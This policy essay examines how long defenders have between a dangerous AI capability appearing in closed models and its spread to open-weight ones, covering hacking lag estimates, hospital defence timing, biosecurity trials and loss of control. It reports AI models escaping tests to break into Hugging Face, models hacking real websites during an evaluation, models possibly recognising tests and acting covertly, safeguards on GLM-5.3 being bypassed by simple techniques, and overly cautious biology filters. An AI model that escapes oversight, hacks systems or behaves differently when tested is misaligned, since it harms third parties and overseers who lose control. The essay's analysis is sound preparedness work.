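If nobody predicts a capability before a closed model shows it, the buffer is roughly the lag between closed and open-weight models. The AI Security Institute's first published estimate of that lag for hacking, in July 2026, put the open-weight GLM-5.2 four months behind on the 70 narrow tasks and almost seven months behind on the simulated networks. The institute's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months, so it had shrunk by about a third.

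Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2025 estimate that put the lag in general ability at about three months. The table below gives two of the group's later estimates. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a US government evaluation, compares both kinds of ability.

| Source | Open-weight models tested | Lag in hacking | Lag in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Several from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | Not measured |
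| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | Not measured |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | Not measured | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Not measured |

Epoch AI found a longer lag in hacking than in general ability, while CAISI found the opposite, so neither pattern seems to hold generally. The two groups tested different models on different tasks, and the choice of tasks matters because a model may have seen public test questions in training. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but GLM-5.2 did much worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test that CAISI wrote.

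The lag between closed and open-weight models also changes when closed models jump ahead. The AI Security Institute's July estimate compares GLM-5.2 with closed models from February 2026 and earlier. The institute warned that the estimate couldn't show whether open-weight models would match the big jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April as quickly as they matched the earlier models.

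All these figures measure the time from one public release to another. A hospital can have longer than that to prepare because criminals need time to put a new model to use, but it can also have less time because the figures compare models by ability and leave out price. A full attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, so an attacker using the open model could make nearly twice as many attempts for the same money.

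Better software around a model can also shorten the time. A *harness* connects a model to tools and memory so it can carry out long tasks. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, describes how the researcher Niels Provos used one to reproduce some of Mythos Preview's findings with weaker Claude models that anyone could pay to use. The start-up Aisle says it has done something similar with open models. These are mild examples of what Toner worries about, a technique that improves models everyone already has.

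### From April to August 2026

Warning signs appeared before April. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the American policy institute IAPS, notes that AI models already had sophisticated hacking abilities throughout 2025 and that Opus 4.6 was a notable step up in February 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in well-tested open-source software, besides the 22 that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox.

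Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April but did not release it to the public. It gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in widely used software before attackers had a similar model. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) recall that they proposed such a coalition in May 2025 and named as possible members Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which joined Glasswing.

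Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox that April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the model found 271 of them, 180 of high severity. More than 100 people contributed code. The team worked this fast partly because it had already built a system for finding, checking and tracking flaws with Opus 4.6, and only had to swap in the new model. That system was a preparatory action, in the hospital plan's terms. An older generic defence also worked. Mozilla had redesigned part of Firefox to block a whole type of attack instead of fixing each case, and its logs showed many failed attempts by AI models to use that route.

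Governments reacted over the next two months. On 2 June President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme for companies to share new models with the government up to 30 days before release. Ten days later the United States restricted exports of two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of a reported way to bypass their safeguards. While that restriction was in force, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download.

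On 22 June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, told company boards that they had months, not years, to act. Lawfare reads this as an admission that governments can no longer confine the capability to well-meaning users. The next day, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations.

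In July the security firm Sysdig reported what it believed was the first ransomware attack that an AI agent had carried out from start to finish. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Aspen Digital, Hugging Face investigated the break-in with GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on the leading closed models blocked its requests. Restrictions that lengthen the buffer can therefore also hinder defenders.

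Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company said the model was so good at exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened safety controls. Selected security partners got access during the delay. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the weights came out on 25 August, three days early, so the delay added only 11 days to the buffer.

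### Whether GLM-5.3 had caught up

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

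GLM-5.3 did less well on whole attacks. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage scenarios, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model but behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Epoch AI's figure of a six-to-seven-month lag, counted back from August, would also put GLM-5.3 level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

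In mid-October, GLM-5.3 was still the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index. The buffer after Mythos Preview was therefore about 20 weeks for writing exploits and probably more than six months for general hacking ability.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe sees serious danger at a lower level of capability. With GLM-5.2, criminals could already run teams of AI agents through the stages of a break-in with only occasional supervision. The first closed model at about that level, Opus 4.6, came out in February and GLM-5.2 followed in June, so the buffer lasted about four months.

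### Finding flaws and fixing them

AI sped up the search for flaws much more than the repairs. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in the first weeks. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and published the results on 22 May, though not the underlying data:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,587 |
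| Reported to the people who maintain the software | About 530 |
| Fixed by 22 May | 75 |

Maintainers had fixed only about one in seven of the serious flaws reported to them. The project was only six or seven weeks old, so that share probably rose later. But several maintainers had already asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't design fixes fast enough.

Organisations also have to install a fix once it is published. Aspen Digital reports that the median time to resolve a flaw on the US government's list of actively exploited flaws has risen from 32 days to 43. This doesn't prove that AI caused the slowdown, since the mix of flaws may have changed. Attackers now start exploiting a flaw, on average, less than a day after its disclosure. That average covers only flaws that attackers exploit, but a hospital can't know in advance which those will be.

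Mozilla kept up because it owns its software, pays its engineers and can send updates straight to users. Small open-source projects run by volunteers often lack the staff to keep up, and hospitals can't fix most of their software themselves. The engineer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, argues that deployment is now the hard part. Some critical systems need a technician on site, and others need a gradual rollout to avoid downtime. Fixing current software also doesn't protect a power grid that still runs Windows Server 2012.

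Ee and Kraprayoon call hospitals, utilities and port authorities "trailing-edge organizations". These organizations have underinvested in security for years, and have managed partly because skilled attackers were scarce. Access to a better model doesn't help them much if nobody there can supervise it or judge its results. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic of open releases similarly says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

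### What defenders finished in time

Each fix for a known flaw is a tailored defence, and defenders completed many of these fixes before GLM-5.3's weights came out. They were much further from finishing the programmes that would help hospitals and utilities.

| Measure | Latest known status before 25 August |
|---|---|
| Fixes for the 271 Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview found | Finished in April |
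| Fixes for about 530 serious open-source flaws | 75 finished by 22 May |
| Rules on which flaws American federal agencies must fix first | In force |
| An American clearinghouse for newly found flaws | Announced on 14 July, with few details on how it would check and rank fixes |
| AI security tools for American infrastructure operators | Part of the order of 2 June, but the councils that could coordinate the work had no members yet |
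| Automated patching tools for American hospitals | In development, with more than $40 million of government money |

The finished work mostly needed one organisation to act on its own systems, while the unfinished programmes needed money, staff and agreement from many organisations. Most of the unfinished programmes started only after Mythos Preview had made the coming threat clear.

Twenty weeks is enough time to install a fix that already exists. The median time to install one is 43 days, so a typical organisation would have a fix in place by 25 August if it was released by mid-July. This estimate may be optimistic, because the median comes from flaws under active attack, which organisations should treat as urgent. Fixing known flaws also does not end the danger. GLM-5.3 later turned newly published Firefox fixes into working attacks.

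Ee and Kraprayoon note that flawed hardware can stay in service for decades. No plausible delay to a model release would last that long, so they recommend giving defenders early notice so that they can prepare workarounds.

Under the hospital plan, if the health ministry had started all three tailored measures on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, emergency patching would have been ready about seven weeks before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Provider-level filtering, which takes six months, would have been about six weeks late. It would have been on time if the ministry had already signed the standby contract and recorded the traffic, because those steps cut the lead time to three months. Device replacement would have been 31 months late. To finish it by August 2026, the ministry would have had to start in August 2023, five months after GPT-4's release.

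### Whether a trigger agreed in 2025 would have worked

If the ministry had agreed at the end of 2025 on a trigger for filtering but had prepared nothing, the result would have depended on what the trigger measured.

| Trigger | When it would have been met | When filtering would have been ready | Compared with 25 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed model finds serious unknown flaws in well-tested software | February 2026 | August 2026 | About on time |
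| A closed model builds complete exploits on its own | Early April | Early October | 6 weeks late |
| An AI agent carries out a whole ransomware attack | July | January 2027 | 4 to 5 months late |
| An open-weight model builds complete exploits on its own | Late August | Late February 2027 | 6 months late |

So a trigger based on closed models would have come in time for filtering or slightly too late, and any of the first three triggers would have left enough time to install patches that already existed. Waiting for an open-weight model would have used up the whole buffer.

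The ministry could also have chosen the right signpost and still acted too late. The best evidence in late 2025 was that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones. Because filtering needed six months, a ministry that planned for the midpoint of 8 months could have waited two months after a closed model reached the level. Filtering would then have been ready in early December, more than three months late. If filtering had needed less time and the ministry had waited correspondingly longer to start, it would have been just as late. If it had planned for the low end of the range, 6 months, it would have started in April and been only six weeks late.

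The February trigger does best in the table, but this judgement depends partly on hindsight, because we now know that finding flaws came shortly before exploiting them. In 2025 a ministry might just as reasonably have watched a general index or waited for a trial with novices. It would also have relied on AISI's estimate that hacking ability was doubling every eight months, which AISI cut to less than five months in February.

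It was also not obvious in April that the trigger had been met. Few outsiders could test Mythos Preview, and Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that restricted access makes a developer's claims harder to check. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) was still weighing sceptics' arguments, including that GPT-5.5 did as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. A minister who was asked for $60 million could have used the same arguments to delay the decision, which is a reason to agree in advance whose test counts. AISI had tested both models and published its view by mid-May, which would have been late for filtering but early enough for emergency patching.

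The broad strategy was easier to identify in advance. In 2025, Toner described the buffer and what to do with it, and Ee and Kraprayoon proposed something very similar to Glasswing 11 months before it started. Both proposals would have given the ministry reason to begin low-cost preparation that year, though neither could give a date.

Finally, the table treats 25 August as the day the hospitals' defences stopped being enough, but nobody has shown that those defences became inadequate. Blanco relays AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that, as of 6 October, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. The absence of reports is weak evidence, because only six weeks had passed and victims often can't tell which model an intruder used. Still, it is possible that the February trigger would have been a false alarm for filtering, at least for the first few months.

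## Threats that may come with too little warning

Defenders saw several warning signs of AI-enabled hacking, one after another, before anyone could download a model that built complete attacks. Other AI threats may come with fewer warning signs, or none.

The researchers who developed adaptive pathways list the conditions under which the method is especially useful, and three matter most here. Planners need to be able to put a measure in place quickly relative to how fast the threat changes, detect a trend, and decide in stages, so that a small first step doesn't commit them to later ones. Rising seas meet all three conditions, since the water rises by millimetres a year, gauges have recorded it for over a century, and London can raise its walls in steps.

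### Biological attack

The hospitals can watch for a rise in network attacks because they already face about 30 a year. Serious biological attacks are so rare that the first one may be the first visible sign that the danger has grown. If AI raised their average rate from once in 50 years to once in 10, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of no attack in the next ten years. At the old rate the chance would be 82 per cent, so ten years without an attack would be only weak evidence that the danger is low.

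Attempts are more frequent than attacks, and some are visible. The American broadcaster WDBO reports that Anthropic found users trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could also count suspicious orders. But AI companies can't see what people do with downloaded models, and according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), AI agents already do better than the median expert at getting around the screening of DNA orders. Suppliers could therefore catch fewer suspicious orders while the danger rises.

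Planners can instead test how much AI helps people who lack the skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

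The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent in the other group, though chance could explain that gap. More of the AI group also completed each of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, except one. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimate that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (95 per cent range 0.74 to 2.6).

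Knowledge doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

This is fairly reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but the trial would make a poor signpost. So few people finished in either group that, by the researchers' calculation, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. An 80 per cent chance would have required more than 600 participants. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. A determined attacker might do better, though they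 would have to obtain the working laboratory and materials that the trial provided.

The trial was also slow. Open-weight models were only a few months behind closed ones, and the results came out almost eight months after the first session. By then, people could probably download a model as good as those in the trial.

Tests on computers are faster but may exaggerate the danger. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helped the novices, but the trial had few participants and one extreme result, and nobody tested the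 plans in a laboratory.

### Anthropic's biology thresholds

Companies have to judge each new model before such trials can finish. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop new ones.

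Anthropic finds it hard to tell whether its models have reached CB-1, so it treats them as if they had. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer for this ability had already begun, because OpenAI had described its models as close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. A government that accepted Toner's judgement would have started work on its defences before the laboratory trial's results came out.

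CB-2 is harder still. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below it but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same decision on Mythos 5.1, citing the model's lack of new ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. The evidence was mixed. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it zero. In an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, graders couldn't reliably tell the work of plant disease specialists from that of general microbiologists when both groups had AI.

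In November Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. Graders estimated that experts would need 15 working days to reproduce what teams did with the model in 16 hours, compared with 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but wants to know what score would have changed it. Mowshowitz expects someone to find a way around the models' weaknesses one day, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

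That doubt is reasonable. The health ministry chose its 20-hour limit before testing any model, whereas Anthropic has published no comparable number for CB-2 and has to interpret the scores after seeing them. Anthropic has also changed its definition of CB-2, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that the new wording covers only replacing scarce experts and leaves out other routes to a new weapon.

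Anthropic has partly made up for this by restricting access to the advanced biology abilities of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, although it judged that neither had reached the CB-2 threshold. Governments could likewise start their cheaper defences while the evidence is still unclear.

### Sudden gains in models already released

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* compares how AI models gain abilities with how water freezes at a certain temperature. Measures of training progress improve smoothly, but a model can suddenly become able to do a particular task. For example, OpenAI's o3 solved over a quarter of the problems in a hard mathematics benchmark. Earlier models had solved 2 per cent, and the mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to remain too hard for AI for several years.

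If a new closed model brings a jump in capabilities, defenders usually have some months before an open-weight model catches up. They don't have that time if the jump comes from a new technique for using models that people have already downloaded, because nobody can recall the copies. Better harnesses have already produced mild gains of this kind, and some models gain new abilities when they can use more computing power on each problem.

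If someone published a tool that tripled the length of the intrusions that open-weight models can complete, the ministry's reading would go from 5 hours to 15 overnight. At the assumed pace, it would reach the 20-hour limit two months later, but emergency patching takes three months and filtering takes six.

To allow for a jump of that size, the ministry would have to divide its trigger values by three. The trigger for emergency patching would fall from 13.2 hours to 4.4, and the one for filtering from 8.7 hours to 2.9. Both are below today's reading of 5 hours, so the ministry would have to start both measures now. Whether it should depends on how likely it thinks such a jump is, and past trends provide little evidence about a technique that nobody has invented.

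The ministry can at least retest older models whenever a promising tool appears. Retesting could reveal the gain in capability before many criminals have learned to use the tool, though it won't provide advance warning.

### Loss of control

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. Toner excludes this danger from the argument for adaptation buffers. Societies have a lot of experience with technologies that give criminals stronger tools, and have usually adapted over time. Toner is much less confident that adapting would work with machines smarter than people, because societies have no experience with them.

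There may also be no buffer, because the first model with the necessary abilities could escape control while it is still inside the company that built it.

Detecting a trend is difficult too. Researchers have identified some worrying abilities, such as deceiving people and making copies of a model without help. But Somani and colleagues, writing for RAND, found no consensus on which abilities could lead to loss of control or on the best warning signs. Detection depends mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested.

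Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges similar limits. Its models may be better at acting covertly and may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow. Anthropic has already found that Mythos 5.1 had somewhat stronger covert abilities than earlier models, though not by enough to change its risk assessment. Nobody knows how to turn such a finding into a date by which defences must be ready.

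Developers can also miss behaviour that is easier to detect than hidden intentions. Mowshowitz points out that models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times in one of Anthropic's evaluations, and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

Acting in stages could be dangerous here because containment may no longer work once an AI system controls substantial resources. Somani and colleagues also found no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response. Gomez and colleagues have since proposed escalating any loss of control immediately, but this would give no advance warning. The RAND report recommends agreeing on criteria for detection, preparing rapid containment measures and holding regular exercises. Developers and governments can take these steps without knowing which model will cause trouble,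 so they have no reason to wait for a trigger.

### Harms that build up slowly

Influence campaigns, by contrast, let governments try a measure, see whether it helps and then add another, because one more batch of false posts usually does little damage. WDBO reports that Anthropic's findings of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 include state-sponsored groups using Anthropic's models to spread propaganda.

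Propaganda campaigns lack a tipping point, because nobody has agreed how much propaganda an election can withstand. The number of known campaigns also depends on how hard companies look for them.

Planners could watch for an unusual rise instead of a fixed level, but this can miss a slow change. Suppose an alarm goes off when a year's count is 25 per cent higher than the previous year's. If the count grows by 15 per cent a year, the alarm never goes off, although the count doubles in five years. A second alarm that compares each year with a fixed starting year would catch the slow rise.

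Planners can also use adaptive pathways when they can't put a number on the point at which a measure fails. They can instead rank the measures by how much change each could handle. For example, they might judge that checking who runs large accounts would cope with more AI-written propaganda than labelling posts would. They can then decide at fixed dates whether to move to the next measure, as the Environment Agency does when it revises the Thames plan. Fixed reviews are too slow for a sudden threat but suit one that grows over years, as long as somebody decides beforehand what evidence each review will consider.

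### The argument that triggers will fail

These difficulties add up to a general argument against relying on triggers:

1. AI abilities can jump.
2. The jump may be hidden.
3. The defences take years to build.
4. A single miss may be catastrophic.

If all four are true, planners who wait for a trigger will eventually start too late, with disastrous results, so they should build the defences now.

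The evidence supports the first premise, but a jump in ability need not cause an equal jump in harm. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that technology spreads slowly through the economy because companies have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulators. They accept that this offers little protection against misuse, since attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt the technology. Slow adoption may help attackers, because organisations such as hospitals would also be slow to adopt the better defences they need.

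Kapoor and Narayanan have a better answer for physical attacks. Someone who wants to release a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and AI helps less with these than with information. The trial with novices fits this view. That may change, since AI systems have already planned and carried out some laboratory experiments on their own.

Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders made good use of them. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because the older tools found flaws without carrying out whole attacks, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that early internet worms briefly gave attackers an advantage.

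AI capabilities sometimes jump without the public knowing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in August that it had an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. But criminals can't use such a model unless they steal it, and a duty to report test results would restore much of the warning time lost to secrecy. This reasoning doesn't apply to loss of control, where the hidden model is itself the danger.

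It also assumes that the developer's monitoring works. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biological weapons filters did not run on those chats for eleven months. A trigger that depends on one company's monitoring can fail without anyone noticing, so governments need a second source. They can also treat an unclear result as a positive one, as Anthropic does with CB-1.

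The third premise is true of some defences, but it doesn't show that triggers fail. For the hospitals' devices, applying the timing rule meant starting at once. Planners go wrong if they wait for a signal when their own calculations show it can't arrive in time.

The possibility of catastrophe is the strongest reason to act early. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* observes that when harm spreads through connected systems, each delay can multiply the damage, while early precautions usually add a fixed burden. It suggests acting on incomplete evidence, for example by tightening safety standards after interim test results.

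The cost-loss rule leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose a vaccine against one virus costs $2 billion and would prevent $1 trillion in losses if someone released that virus. The vaccine is worth buying if the chance of an attack is above 0.2 per cent. No test of an AI model could show that the chance is lower than that, so waiting for a trigger makes little sense.

But planners rarely know which virus an attacker would choose. If there are 100 equally likely candidates, the vaccine helps in only one attack in 100, and it is worth buying only if the chance of some attack is above 20 per cent. A stockpile of masks that costs the same and avoids only a tenth of the losses, but works against all 100 viruses, is worth buying if that chance is above 2 per cent. So the risk of catastrophe is a good reason to act without waiting for a trigger, but it often favours generic defences over tailored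 ones.

### When warning is shorter than lead time

Planners who expect less warning than they need have four options, and they can combine them.

| Option | Case for | Case against | Most suitable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the tailored defence now | It is ready however suddenly the threat arrives | The money is wasted if the threat takes another form, and the defence may go out of date | One threat stands out and the possible loss is far larger than the cost |
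| Shorten its lead time | It is cheap and postpones the main choice until planners know more | Some steps can't go faster, and preparations may expire | The remaining lead time would fit within the expected warning |
| Delay the capability's spread | It gives all defenders more time at once | It blocks useful work, usually lasts only months and can't recall released models | Defenders can finish something specific in the time gained |
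| Strengthen generic defences | They work without a correct forecast and help in other emergencies | They are often weaker against any one threat and need many organisations to act | Nobody can tell which attack will come, or when |

Building now makes sense for the hospitals' oldest devices, because the flaws already exist and replacing the devices takes so long. It makes less sense for a vaccine against one of many possible viruses, where shortening the lead time is more promising. Toner suggests building the capacity to scale up production of whatever vaccine or treatment is needed. Scientists would still need time to identify the virus and test the vaccine, so masks and other generic measures have to limit the damage until then.

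Companies already delay the spread of some abilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two are the same model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and hacking, but organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Such limits also affect harmless work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, after an update, biology questions caused about 85 per cent fewer switches to a weaker model, so many of the earlier switches had evidently been unnecessary.

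Kapoor and Narayanan warn that governments would need increasingly intrusive rules to make a delay last, including limits on open-weight models. They cite the American government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which were eventually abandoned but could have held back the technology that now protects online banking. They also fear that one cheaper way of training models could leave a country exposed if it relies on restrictions alone. These objections are strong against a permanent ban but weaker against a delay of a few months, which Kapoor and Narayanan agree can help defenders prepare.

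Delaying a model's release helps defenders only if they use the extra time. Releasing GLM-5.3 six weeks later would have left enough time for provider-level filtering, but only if the ministry had started as soon as Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Generic defences are justified in the widest range of scenarios, but they are harder to organise than they look. A president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, whereas better hospital security or disease monitoring requires money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is one reason governments have neglected such work. Because generic defences take a long time to set up, planners who expect little warning should start on them first.
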